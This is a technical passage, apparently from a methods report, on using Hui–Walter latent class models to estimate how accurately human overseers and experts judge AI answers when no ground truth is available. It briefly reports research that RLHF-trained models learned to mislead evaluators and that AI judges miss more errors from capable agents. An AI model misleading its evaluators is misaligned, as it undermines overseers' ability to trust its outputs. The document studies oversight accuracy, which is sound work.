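| Mantoux, missed infections | 3.39% | 0.69 |
| Tine, false positives | 1.59% | 0.56 |
| Tine, missed infections | 3.12% | 0.62 |
| Prevalence, school district | 2.68% | 0.71 |
| Prevalence, sanatorium | 71.68% | 1.28 |

The 46 people who tested positive only on the tine test show how the method works. Each was either infected and missed by the Mantoux test, or healthy and falsely positive on the tine test. By the model's estimates, about 31 of the 37 in the sanatorium were infected, compared with fewer than one of the nine in the school district. If Hui and Walter had pooled the groups and treated the Mantoux test as the truth, all 46 would have counted as false positives, and the tine test's false positive rate would have been 4.9% (46 out of 941) instead of 1.6%.

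This division is uncertain. If more of the 46 cases are infections that the Mantoux test missed, fewer can be false alarms on the tine test, so the estimates of these two error rates have a correlation of −0.35.

Hui and Walter checked the results against 362 patients with culture-confirmed pulmonary tuberculosis. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of them and the tine test 3.3%, with standard errors of 0.9 percentage points. The model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1% agree well with those rates. The check covers only sensitivity, because all the patients had tuberculosis. It also may not be fully independent, because the culture results come from the same 1962 study as the sanatorium counts, and some of the 362 patients may already be in the table.

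The example was also easy enough for a simpler procedure, which Greenberg and Jekel had suggested in 1969. It treats the standard test as perfect, but estimates the new test's false positive rate only where the disease is rare and its miss rate only where the disease is common. For the tine test, it gives a false positive rate of 1.7% and a miss rate of 3.4%, almost the same as the full model. Hui and Walter concluded that the simpler procedure is adequate when prevalences are this extreme.

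It works less well in the worked example. The overseer's apparent sensitivity is 0.83 in the easier stratum and its apparent specificity is 0.61 in the harder one, for a Youden index of 0.44. That is better than the pooled 0.375 but short of 0.50. AI answers rarely divide into groups as different as a school and a sanatorium, so the full method is more useful in an oversight experiment.

### The mirror solution

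The negative square root gives the mirror solution, in which "correct" and "wrong" are swapped. With r = −2.5 in the worked example, the prevalences become 20% and 60%, and both raters' estimated accuracies fall below chance.

More data cannot remove this ambiguity. *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) states the general rule that data can identify hidden classes only up to a swap of their labels.

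Hui and Walter exclude the mirror solution by assuming that the standard test has a positive Youden index. An oversight experiment can make the same assumption about the expert without assuming anything about the overseer. Each rater's Youden index equals r × Δ, with the same r for both. The expert's positive index determines the sign of r, and the overseer's index can then be positive or negative. Suppose an overseer accepted 40% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, perhaps because the AI's mistakes were more persuasive than its correct answers. This overseer would accept 44% of the answers in the easier stratum and 52% in the harder one, so Δ would be −0.08. With r = 2.5, r × Δ gives the true Youden index of −0.20.

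Assuming that the expert is better than chance is riskier when researchers deliberately select AI answers that are likely to fool people. If most of the wrong answers fool the expert too, the expert may be worse than chance on those items. The researchers would then choose the mirror solution by mistake and couldn't detect the error from the data.

### When the formulas give impossible values

The formulas recover the true values exactly in the worked example because its counts contain no sampling noise. With small samples, they can give a sensitivity above 100% or have no real solution.

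Suppose that each stratum has only 40 items. In the easier stratum, both raters accept 25, the overseer alone accepts five, the expert alone accepts five and both reject five, which is as close to the expected counts as whole numbers allow. In the harder stratum, the same four counts are 15, 11, 4 and 10, while the expected counts are 13.5, 8.5, 4.5 and 13.5. About 60% of samples of this size would differ from the expected counts by at least this much. Yet the formulas put the expert's sensitivity at 1.04, above the maximum possible value of 1.

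Sampling error in the covariances can also produce impossible estimates. In a stratum where 95% of the answers were correct, the true covariance between these two raters would be only 0.018, and a sample of 40 could easily give a negative estimate. If the other stratum's covariance were positive, the estimated prevalence would exceed 100%.

The square root has no real value when the two raters' acceptance rates move in opposite directions although their verdicts have a positive covariance. If the overseer accepted 2.5 points more in the harder stratum instead of 20 points fewer, with the other figures unchanged, a would be −8, b would be −12 and 4a + k² would be −23. The data would then be inconsistent, because the positive covariances imply that the raters' Youden indices have the same sign, while the acceptance rates imply that the signs differ. With 40 items per stratum, noise alone would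 reverse the order of the overseer's acceptance rates in about 3% of samples.

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, encountered this instability when they applied the formulas to a stream of tumour records and updated the estimates after each record. They left the first 250 steps out of their results because the estimates kept jumping.

For such cases, Hui and Walter recommend maximum likelihood with constraints. A computer searches for the values between 0 and 1 that make the observed counts most probable, again assuming the expert is better than chance. In the sample of 80 items, the expert's estimated sensitivity is exactly 1 and specificity 0.86, while the overseer's estimated sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity 0.48. These estimates reproduce every count to within a fifth of an item.

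They are still poor estimates, since the overseer's true specificity is 0.65. An expert with a sensitivity of 1 never rejects a correct answer, so under the model every answer the expert rejected is wrong. The overseer's estimated specificity is then 15/31, the same figure researchers would get by scoring the overseer directly against the expert's labels. An estimate of exactly 0 or 1 is therefore a sign that the sample is too small or that an assumption has failed, not evidence of a perfect expert.

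Adding raters does not always solve the problem. *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?* simulated models with at least four observations per case. Generally, less than 15% of estimates were at the boundary, but boundary estimates were more common in samples of 100 with five or fewer observations per case.

### Finding the estimates by repeated guessing

The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm is a common way to carry out the search. It alternates between estimating the items' true status and estimating the raters' accuracy. Suppose the starting values for the worked example are Se and Sp of 0.80 for both raters, with half the answers in each stratum correct. By Bayes' rule, an answer then has a 94% chance of being correct if both raters accept it, 50% if they disagree and 6% if both reject it.

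The algorithm uses these chances to divide the counts into correct and incorrect answers. The easier stratum gets 249 × 0.94 + 102 × 0.50 + 49 × 0.06, or about 288 correct answers, which is 72%. The harder stratum gets 200, or 50%. The algorithm then scores both raters against these divided counts, which gives the expert an Se of 0.84 and an Sp of 0.77. The second round recalculates the chances from the new values and moves the prevalences to 77% and 45%. Further rounds bring them towards the true 80% and 40%.

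Every step of EM produces shares and probabilities, so its estimates stay between 0 and 1. EM can still converge to the mirror solution if its starting values are worse than chance. TAGS, a free program for fitting these models that is reproduced in Université d'Angers' *Implémentation de TAGS en R*, automatically swaps the classes back if the two tests' sensitivities and specificities add up to less than their combined error rates.

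On the 1980 tuberculosis data, TAGS reached Hui and Walter's estimates in 27 rounds from a starting guess of 20% prevalence in both groups. It also bootstrapped the data, drawing 5,000 new samples from the observed results and fitting the model to each one. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates ranged from 95.2% to 97.9% for the Mantoux test's sensitivity and from 1.4% to 4.1% for the school district's prevalence.

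The fitted counts matched the observed ones exactly, but this is not evidence that the model is right, because six unknowns can usually fit six independent counts perfectly. TAGS therefore reported that no test of fit was possible. UC Davis, which also distributes TAGS, notes that the program can include reference groups whose true status is known. In an oversight experiment, these groups could be answers that a computer has checked, provided the raters judge them as accurately as the other answers. Each reference group adds counts without adding an unknown prevalence.

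Extra strata also leave spare counts for testing the model, but the square-root solution no longer applies, so researchers have to search for the estimates numerically. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) describes three main ways to do this: direct maximum likelihood, EM and Bayesian fitting. With little prior information, Bayesian results are often extremely similar to those from maximum likelihood, so changing the software won't fix a weak design. The tutorial also warns that the Hui–Walter approach can perform very poorly when the prevalences are similar.

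### Trials on classifiers with known answers

Slote and Lee tested the method on machine-learning classifiers, for which they could look up the true answers afterwards. They first used a clustering method to divide 569 breast tumour records into two groups. They then trained two classifiers to recognise malignant tumours, using 200 of the records and keeping the other 369 for the test. Each classifier used a different set of measurements, so that their errors would be less likely to coincide. Slote and Lee fitted the Hui–Walter model by a Bayesian method with flat priors, which favour no value over another.

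The estimates were usable but rough. One classifier's true miss rate was 45.1%, and the estimate was 45.3%. The other's was 21.1%, and the estimate was 31.0%. The 95% intervals contained all four true error rates but neither of the two true prevalences. In the group where 63.5% of the tumours were malignant, the estimate was 81.9%.

A second trial had far more data but produced worse results. Two classifiers predicted from census records whether each of 6,513 adults earned more than $50,000 a year, and Slote and Lee used women and men as the two groups. The estimated false positive rates were 0.8% and 1.0%, but the true rates were 5.8% and 9.4%. The classifiers missed 55% and 48% of high earners, compared with estimates of 39% and 21%. None of the four intervals contained the true rate, although the prevalence estimates were close.

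Slote and Lee call the results from the two trials generally promising for rough, order-of-magnitude estimates. That seems generous for the census data, where the model estimated the better classifier's Youden index at 0.78 and the true value was 0.43. Sampling noise can't explain such a large gap with thousands of cases. More likely, both classifiers misjudged the same people, for example high earners with unremarkable records. Walter and Irwig note that such shared errors generally make raters look more accurate than they are.

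## Choosing the groups and the number of items

The square-root formulas work for any two strata whose prevalences differ, but the estimates are too imprecise to be useful if the difference is small. Researchers planning an oversight experiment can usually choose both how to group the items and how many to label. The grouping tends to matter more, because halving the difference in prevalence roughly quadruples the number of items needed for the same precision.

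### How the gap affects precision

In the worked example, the strata have prevalences of 80% and 40%, so the full trend from all-wrong to all-correct answers is 2.5 times as long as the part between them. With prevalences of 65% and 55%, it would be ten times as long, so a small sampling error in either stratum would move the ends of the trend a long way.

The delta method, which treats the effect of small sampling errors as linear, shows how large the resulting error is. Record an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, and give each item the score

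(overseer's verdict − 0.35) × (expert's verdict − 0.90).

The overseer accepts 35% of wrong answers and the expert accepts 90% of correct ones. The second bracket therefore averages zero among correct answers and the first averages zero among wrong ones. Under conditional independence, the whole score averages zero in both strata. In a real sample the averages miss zero slightly, and these misses cause the error in the expert's estimated sensitivity:

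(standard error)² ≈ [(1 − π₂)²V₁/n₁ + (1 − π₁)²V₂/n₂] / Δ(overseer)².

V is the variance of the score in a stratum, n is the number of items, and Δ(overseer) is the difference in the overseer's acceptance rate between the strata. In the worked example, V₁ is 0.059 and V₂ is 0.108, so the square root of the numerator is about 0.008. Dividing by Δ(overseer), which is 0.20, gives a standard error of 0.04. With prevalences of 65% and 55%, the numerator hardly changes, but Δ(overseer) falls to 0.05, so the standard error rises to 0.16. Getting back to 0.04 would take about 17 times as many items, or 6,700 per stratum instead of 400.

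The precision of the expert's figures thus depends on how much the overseer's acceptance rate changes, and the precision of the overseer's figures depends on how much the expert's acceptance rate changes. A good expert therefore makes even a weak overseer easy to measure, but the expert is then hard to measure because the overseer is weak. When prevalence changes, the acceptance rate changes more for raters with a higher Youden index, so *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this index, or a simple rescaling of it, for choosing AI judges that must detect differences in prevalence between models.

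The table gives standard errors for 400 items per stratum, with both raters as in the worked example. The last column gives the number of items per stratum needed to estimate the overseer's specificity to within 0.10 with 95% confidence.

| Prevalences | Expert Se | Expert Sp | Overseer Se | Overseer Sp | Items needed per stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 190 |
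| 80% and 40% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 330 |
| 70% and 50% | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1,100 |
| 65% and 55% | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 4,200 |

The last row is only a rough guide, since an estimate 0.16 above a sensitivity of 0.90 would exceed 1. If the researchers knew the true status of all 800 answers, the standard error of the overseer's specificity would be 0.027. Without that knowledge, they need three times as many items for the same precision, even with the 40-point gap.

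The standard errors also depend on where the gap between the prevalences lies. With prevalences of 95% and 55%, the standard error of the overseer's specificity is 0.051, but with 45% and 5% it is 0.029. The gap is 40 points in both cases, but the second design has 600 wrong answers instead of 200, and specificity is estimated from wrong answers. However, the second design also raises the standard error of the overseer's sensitivity from 0.022 to 0.048. Researchers who mainly want to know whether overseers catch bad answers should therefore include a stratum in which the AI is usually wrong.

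### How many items to label

Georgiadis, Johnson and Gardner published a sample-size method for two tests in two populations in 2005. The function *epi.ssdxtest*, in the epiR package for the statistics language R, implements it. The user enters the expected prevalences, sensitivities and specificities and the acceptable margins of error.

Its example concerns two tests for paratuberculosis in cattle, used in two populations with prevalences of 9.3% and 20.4%. Estimating every sensitivity and specificity to within 0.05 with 95% confidence would require testing 63,887 cattle. The prevalences differ by only 11 points and the tests have Youden indices of 0.34 and 0.43, so each test's positive rate differs by only four or five points between the populations. The worked example would need about 4,400 items for the same precision.

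Smaller studies can still be informative. Broyles and Myers (2005), in *Comparing diagnostic tests without a gold standard*, simulated two groups of 250 people, one with a prevalence below 50% and one above. When the model's assumptions held, the average bias was at most 0.01, and the estimates reflected the tests' relative performance correctly 96% of the time.

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, warn against treating several samples from one animal as independent, since they may be highly correlated. Several sentences from one chatbot reply raise the same problem. The usual model also assumes that the items are a small sample from a large population. Johnson, Su and Gardner (2004) developed methods for studies that test all or most of a population, such as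 a whole village. Researchers who label an entire benchmark are in the same position as these studies if they only want to know about those items, but not if they want to predict performance on new ones.

Larger samples reduce only sampling error. The census trial by Slote and Lee went wrong despite its thousands of cases and a prevalence gap of almost 20 points.

### When specificity is nearly perfect

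Rydevik and colleagues were planning a trial of a test that can tell cattle infected with bovine tuberculosis from vaccinated ones. The disease is rare enough that even a few false alarms per thousand animals would be costly. According to earlier modelling, the test would need a specificity of at least 99.85%, and the developers believed that its true specificity was about 99.9%. The trial would therefore have to distinguish a rate of 1 false alarm per 1,000 healthy animals from a rate of 1.5.

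Showing that a test's specificity exceeds 99.85% would take at least 20,000 samples, even with a perfect reference test. Rydevik and colleagues simulated a Hui–Walter design instead, with prevalences of 5% and 20%. With 50,000 animals, they could estimate specificity to within about 0.4 percentage points, which is far too imprecise to show that it exceeded 99.85%. The design needed so many animals partly because it let accuracy differ between vaccinated and unvaccinated animals. Assuming equal accuracy would have roughly halved the number needed.

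They recommend starting with a small pilot on animals whose true status is known from post-mortem examination, and combining its results with those of the main study. The pilot helps most when the main study is small.

An overseer who misses a third of wrong answers, like the one in the worked example, is far easier to measure. But a claim that an overseer misses only one wrong answer in 1,000 would be hard to check for the same reason, especially if the AI rarely gives wrong answers.

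### Candidate groups for AI answers

Good groups have very different prevalences, but each rater is equally accurate in all of them. These aims often conflict, because whatever makes a question hard for the AI may also make its answer hard to judge.

| Strata | Do the prevalences differ? | Do raters keep the same accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Often | Doubtful, especially with different experts for each subject |
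| Difficulty rating | Sometimes widely, sometimes barely | Doubtful |
| Source of the question | Only if the sources differ in difficulty | Plausible for similar sources |
| AI system that wrote the answer | Yes, if one system is much weaker | Plausible, unless one system is more persuasive |

If items are grouped by subject, each group may need different experts, such as lawyers for legal questions and surgeons for surgical ones. Unless the lawyers and surgeons are equally accurate, the model has eight unknowns instead of six, with only six counts to estimate them from. Overseers may also know more about one subject than the other. Neighbouring topics that the same expert can judge, such as algebra and combinatorics, are a safer choice, though the AI may do about equally well on both.

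**Difficulty.** In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on five kinds of task and found that correctness fell noticeably as difficulty rose. For some tasks they could measure difficulty from the question itself, for example by counting the carries in an addition. They also found that people frequently overlooked the models' errors on difficult questions, which suggests the overseer's specificity would be lower in the harder group.

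More recent studies found that difficulty ratings separate prevalences less well. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), which tested AI assistants on questions about the EU's AI Act, the correlation between rated difficulty and correctness was −0.16 or −0.24, depending on how strictly answers were scored. Neither was significant after accounting for the number of criteria an answer had to meet. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of economics exam tasks. Their ratings identified the very hardest tasks but were otherwise barely related to the models' success. It therefore makes sense to run a small pilot first to check that both raters' acceptance rates change with the difficulty rating.

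**Source.** *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that the models were almost always right, with no detectable difference between published and newly written questions. Grouping questions that way would therefore give strata with nearly equal prevalences. Mixing school exams with research-level questions would create a large gap, but it would bring back the problem with difficulty.

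Researchers can group answers by AI system, with a strong and a weak model answering the same questions. This keeps subject and difficulty the same in both groups, and choosing a weaker second model can widen the accuracy gap between them. This looks like the most promising option, but the two models' errors have to be about equally easy to spot.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly this can go wrong. It compares the same language model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Evaluators saw each question only once and did not know which version had written the answer. The training barely changed how often the model was correct, so strata made from the two versions would have almost no gap in correctness. Yet in one question-answering experiment,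 the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

A rater's accuracy can also be stable across models. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), an AI judge's recall for solutions with faulty reasoning was 82.9% on one model's answers and 83.6% on those of a differently trained model. However, people may respond more to a persuasive style than this AI judge did.

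Raters should not know which stratum an item belongs to. An overseer who knows that most answers in a stratum are wrong may become more suspicious, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity there. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* (Gonçalves, Subtil and colleagues, 2012) grouped people by age and fever. The microscope technicians did not know a patient's group, but those who read the rapid test did.

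### Groups formed from verdicts or at random

Strata should not be based on the verdicts under analysis, because the resulting estimates are misleading. If a researcher divides the 800 items of the worked example into the 480 that the expert accepted and the 320 that the expert rejected, the expert's acceptance rate is 100% in one stratum and 0% in the other, and both covariances are zero. The formulas then give a = b = 0 and k = r = 1, so the estimated prevalences are 100% and 0% and the expert appears perfect. The overseer's scores are 0.80 and 0.575, the same misleading values as when the expert was treated as the truth. Dividing the items by the overseer's verdicts would make the overseer appear perfect instead.

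An outside judge's verdicts can define valid strata if the judge's errors are independent of both raters' errors. An AI judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 would split the 800 items into a group in which 87% of the answers are correct and a group in which 16% are. This amounts to using a third label on every item. But independence is hard to defend if the overseer gets help from a similar AI.

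Strata based on an AI judge's confidence carry a similar risk. Jain and colleagues sampled their AI fact-checker up to 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the samples agreed. The crowd was also less accurate on the sentences where the AI was least confident. Its majority vote was right on 71.3% of the 280 lowest-confidence sentences, compared with about 82% of the rest.

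A random split fails for a different reason. The halves differ in prevalence only by chance, but the formulas can still produce believable estimates. Suppose the overseer accepts 265 of the 400 items in one half and 255 in the other, the expert accepts 244 and 236, and the covariance is 0.09 in both. These differences are well within sampling noise, but the formulas would give the overseer a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.69, and the expert 0.87 and 0.67. The overseer would seem more accurate than the expert because of a few items that happened to land in one half.

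### A study that gave up its two populations

In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, Calvo-Urbano, Léger and colleagues (2023) examined whether a urine test for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, works on livestock. They tested 195 animals in Senegal and compared the results with a combination of three other tests. They had planned to treat slaughtered and living animals as two populations, but the observed prevalences were too similar, so they merged the groups and relied on prior information about prevalence and the accuracy of the comparison tests.

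Separating cattle from sheep and goats would have violated the assumption of constant accuracy. An earlier study had found infection in about 80% of cattle, compared with 16% to 26% of sheep and goats, but the urine test's estimated sensitivity also differed between these groups. It was 81% in cattle and 49% in sheep and goats at one of the two sites, and 62% and 12% at the other, where a different parasite species dominated. The test seemed about equally accurate in slaughtered and living animals, but the difference in infection rates between those groups was too small to be usable.

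The resulting estimates were imprecise. Only eight of the 56 cattle were negative on the comparison tests, so the 95% interval for the urine test's specificity in cattle at the first site ran from 5% to 98%. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues note that more animals and a wider range of prevalences would have made the estimates more precise.

### What a third or fourth stratum adds

Each stratum beyond the second leaves two more spare counts for checking the model.

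Suppose the worked example gains a third stratum of 400 items, of which the expert accepts 60%. Given the expert's accuracy in the first two strata, the prevalence must be (0.60 − 0.15)/0.75 = 60%. The overseer should accept 260 of the items (65%), including 192 that the expert also accepts. A large departure from either count would mean that an assumption has failed.

The check is not very sensitive at this sample size. If the overseer's specificity fell from 0.65 to 0.50 in the new stratum, the overseer would accept 284 items instead of 260. Sampling error in this comparison is about 11 items, so a difference of 24 could easily go unnoticed. Some failures also remain no matter how many strata are used. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) warns that dividing the sample into more populations does not solve the problem of dependence between tests.

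Extra strata may also have fewer distinct prevalences than there are strata. In the study by Gonçalves and colleagues, three of the four groups had a prevalence of about 10% and the fourth had 3%. *Test characteristics of the tuberculin skin test and post-mortem examination* used ten veterinary districts in Northern Ireland as strata for two tests, which leaves 16 spare counts. The researchers then divided the cattle by characteristics such as age at death and refitted the model within each part to check whether the accuracy estimates changed. An oversight experiment with many subjects could likewise fit the model separately to short and long answers.

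## When accuracy differs between groups or errors are shared

The Hui–Walter formulas assume constant accuracy and conditional independence, but judgements of AI answers will rarely satisfy either exactly. When one assumption fails, the formulas usually still return believable values, which fit the data perfectly because six unknowns can reproduce six counts. We know the true values in the worked example, so we can see how far off the estimates are.

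### When hard questions are also hard to judge

Suppose that both raters lose ten points of sensitivity and ten points of specificity in the harder stratum. The overseer then has Se 0.75 and Sp 0.55 there, and the expert has Se 0.80 and Sp 0.75. Of the 400 harder answers, both raters now accept 123, only the overseer accepts 105, only the expert accepts 65 and both reject 107. The acceptance rates are 0.57 and 0.47, and the covariance is 0.04. The easier stratum has not changed. The formulas then have a = 1.19, b = 0.79, k = 0.60 and r = 2.26, which gives these estimates:

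| Quantity | True value, easier stratum | True value, harder stratum | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer Se | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Overseer Sp | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Expert Se | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Expert Sp | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Prevalence | 80% | 40% | 63% and 19% |

Both estimated sensitivities are higher than the true values in either stratum, and both estimated specificities are lower. The raters are worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones in the harder stratum, so the covariance between their labels there is only 0.04, when it would have been 0.09 with constant accuracy. Because the model assumes constant accuracy, it can fit this weak association only by underestimating the share of correct answers in that stratum, at 19% instead of 40%. But the overseer accepts 57% of the answers there. Under the model's estimate, most of those acceptances must be mistakes,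 which lowers the overseer's estimated specificity.

The estimate of the overseer's Youden index is much more accurate, at 0.41 compared with a true value of 0.39 over all 800 answers. For the overseer's specificity, the figure that matters most to safety researchers, the formulas give 0.51, but the true value over all the wrong answers is 0.575. Scoring the overseer directly against the expert's labels would have given 0.50, so the correction barely improves the estimate, and labelling more items would not help.

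When one rater's accuracy varies between strata, the estimates for a rater whose accuracy is constant can also be biased. Suppose that only the overseer's sensitivity changes, from 0.85 in the easier stratum to 0.75 in the harder one. The formulas then give the overseer a sensitivity of 0.87 and the correct specificity of 0.65. They also get the expert's sensitivity right, but they put the expert's specificity at 0.75 instead of 0.85. The overseer's estimate of 0.87 fits the simulations in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*. When a test's sensitivity differed between populations, the estimate leaned towards its value in the population with the highest prevalence, which supplied most of the data.

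Strata based on difficulty are prone to this kind of failure, because a longer chain of reasoning gives the AI more chances to make a mistake and the raters more steps to check.

Court verdicts raise the same problem, as Spencer (2008) describes in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* In 1998 Gastwirth and Sinclair treated judges and juries as two raters of a defendant's guilt in 411 trials from the 1950s, with burglary and car theft as the two strata. The judge in each trial had reported a verdict alongside the jury's. Using the Hui–Walter model, they estimated that judges convict 0% of innocent defendants, with a standard error of 40 percentage points, and that juries convict 0.9%. Spencer doubts that error rates were constant, because cases vary in difficulty and strength of evidence. Spencer's own model of 271 later trials, which included ratings of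 the evidence, gave estimates of 37% for judges and 25% for juries. The two sets of trials also differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the assumption of constant error rates.

### How much judges' accuracy varies in practice

The clearest measurements come from AI judges, which researchers can run on thousands of items. AgentRewardBench is a collection of AI agents' attempts at tasks on websites, with expert labels and the verdicts of automatic judges. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give three judges' sensitivities for short and long attempts:

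| Judge | Shortest third of attempts | Longest third of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 0.48 |

These figures come from an earlier analysis of the public data. Ameur and colleagues don't name that analysis and didn't rerun it. They don't claim that length itself causes the drop. Longer attempts may differ in other ways, for instance because struggling agents take more steps. Whatever the cause, using short and long attempts as strata would badly violate the assumption of constant accuracy.

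Asking the judge several times and taking the majority vote would make the difference larger. Ameur and colleagues point out that a majority vote over independent calls raises any accuracy that is above one half and lowers any that is below it. With five calls per attempt, AER's sensitivity would rise from 0.84 to 0.97 on the short attempts and fall from 0.18 to about 0.05 on the long ones.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents, found that accuracy peaked on attempts of medium length rather than falling steadily with length. Judges had difficulty with short attempts, and their accuracy dropped markedly on the longest.

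*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied code written by 35 AI agents for 250 real software issues. Three AI judges read each patch without running it, and their verdicts were compared with the results of the software's own tests. GPT-5 mini accepted between 9.5% and 90% of the failed patches, depending on which agent had written them. The judges accepted more failed patches from the more capable agents, even among patches for the same issue. The acceptance rate for failed patches was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the other half.

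This weakens the case for using a strong and a weak AI system as strata, which otherwise looked like the most promising option. The two systems would differ in prevalence as intended, but the strong system's mistakes would be harder to catch. Li's judges were AI models that saw only the patch, so the accuracy of human overseers who can run the code may be more stable.

Difficulty also had a large effect, but its direction depended on the kind of task. The judges were more lenient on hard coding issues, accepting failed patches 38 to 48 percentage points more often when no other agent had solved the issue than when all of them had. Li had predicted the opposite, because on AgentRewardBench the judges accepted 12% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one had. Researchers therefore can't adjust for difficulty by assuming that raters are always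 more lenient on hard material.

Unstable accuracy also affects researchers who avoid the Hui–Walter design and instead borrow the expert's accuracy from an earlier audit. Ameur and colleagues derived the resulting error in the estimated share of correct answers. If the audit found Se₀ and Sp₀, with Youden index J₀, and the rater's true values on the new items are Se and Sp, the estimate is off by

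[π(Se − Se₀) + (1 − π)(Sp₀ − Sp)] / J₀.

Suppose researchers audited the expert on the easier stratum and applied the resulting sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.85 to the harder one, where the true values are 0.80 and 0.75. The error in estimated prevalence is (−0.04 + 0.06) / 0.75, or about +0.03, so the estimate is 43% instead of 40%. It is this small because the errors from overstating sensitivity and specificity nearly cancel. The estimates of the overseer's accuracy are further off. In the harder stratum, the same correction gives the overseer a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.52, when the true values are 0.75 and 0.55.

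In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that carrying a judge's accuracy over in this way caused errors of up to 24.5 points, and ranking the agents by their corrected scores gave the wrong order in all 250 runs. Li used real data and corrected each new agent version's score with the judge's error rates on the previous version. The correction raised the average error in the comparison between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

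### When the raters make the same mistakes

Raters can share bad habits as well as mistaken beliefs. According to *Aligning Agents via Planning*, AI judges tend to reward an agent for retrying a failed step, even if the agent only repeats the call that failed. Two judges with this habit would accept the same bad attempts.

Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, describe such shared errors with a formula from Vacek (1985). The share of correct answers that both raters accept is

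Se(overseer) × Se(expert) + covariance,

where the covariance measures how much more often the raters agree on correct answers than independence would predict. Wrong answers have a covariance of their own.

In the second failure of the worked example, both covariances are 0.03 and each rater's accuracy is the same in both strata. The two raters make the same mistake on 48 of the 800 items instead of 24. Each rater's acceptance rates stay the same, but the covariance in each stratum rises by 0.03, to 0.09 and 0.12. In the formulas, a = 1.5, b = 2, k = 1.5 and r = 2.87.

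| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer Se | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Overseer Sp | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Expert Se | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Expert Sp | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Prevalence, easier stratum | 80% | 76% |
| Prevalence, harder stratum | 40% | 41% |

Shared errors make both raters look better than they are, and the overseer's estimated Youden index rises from 0.50 to 0.57. Some covariance remains even where every answer is wrong or every answer is correct. The formulas extend the trend past these points to where the covariance reaches zero, so they give acceptance rates that are too low for wrong answers and too high for correct ones.

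Scoring the overseer directly against the expert's pooled labels would have given exactly the right answer here. The overseer accepts 408 of the 480 answers the expert accepts, an apparent sensitivity of 0.85, and rejects 208 of the 320 the expert rejects, an apparent specificity of 0.65. On the expert's 96 mistakes, the overseer loses credit for 48 correct judgements and gains credit for 48 shared mistakes. These effects cancel exactly only in this example, but the first always lowers the overseer's apparent accuracy and the second always raises it. The Hui–Walter formulas remove only the effect of the lost credit.

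Simulations of medical tests are more encouraging. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence produces biased estimates and intervals that miss the true value too often. But assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect, which earlier studies had also found. The worked example is an exception because its raters share a large part of their errors. An overseer and an expert could also do so if the overseer relies on an AI assistant and the expert has used a similar one.

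Differences in difficulty can also create shared errors within a stratum. In Dendukuri and Joseph's example of a parasitic infection, severe cases have more parasites to find, so two tests that both work better on severe cases will tend to miss the same mild ones. The same can happen with AI answers when a stratum mixes easy and hard questions.

The effect is small unless the raters' accuracy varies a lot. If both raters are ten points less accurate on half of the items in a stratum, the covariance is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. A covariance of 0.03 would require a difference of about 35 points. A ten-point difference therefore does much less harm when both strata contain the same mix of easy and hard questions than when the difference is between the strata.

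### Why the estimates are usually too flattering

A latent class model divides items into two hidden classes, chosen so that the raters' errors are as independent as possible within each class. These classes need not be "correct" and "wrong". If both raters respond to how sound an answer looks, the model will separate answers that look sound from those that do not, and its accuracy estimates will measure how well the raters detect that appearance.

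Spencer builds on a proof by Uebersax (1988) that this makes raters look too accurate under two conditions. The raters must be better than chance at detecting the model's classes, and within a class they must be equally likely to accept a correct answer and a wrong one. Their true rate of accepting wrong answers is then an average of a low rate for wrong answers that look unsound and a high rate for those that look sound. The model's estimate is the low rate alone, so the true rate can't be lower than the estimate. The same argument applies to the rejection of correct answers.

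The gap can be very large. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* has data on three hearing tests that 666 people took, along with a reference test that showed who was really impaired. Spencer compares the model's error rates with those from the reference:

| Test | False positives, model | False positives, reference | Misses, model | Misses, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
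| 1 | 13% | 40% | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 13% | 36% | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 31% | 54% | 10% | 25% |

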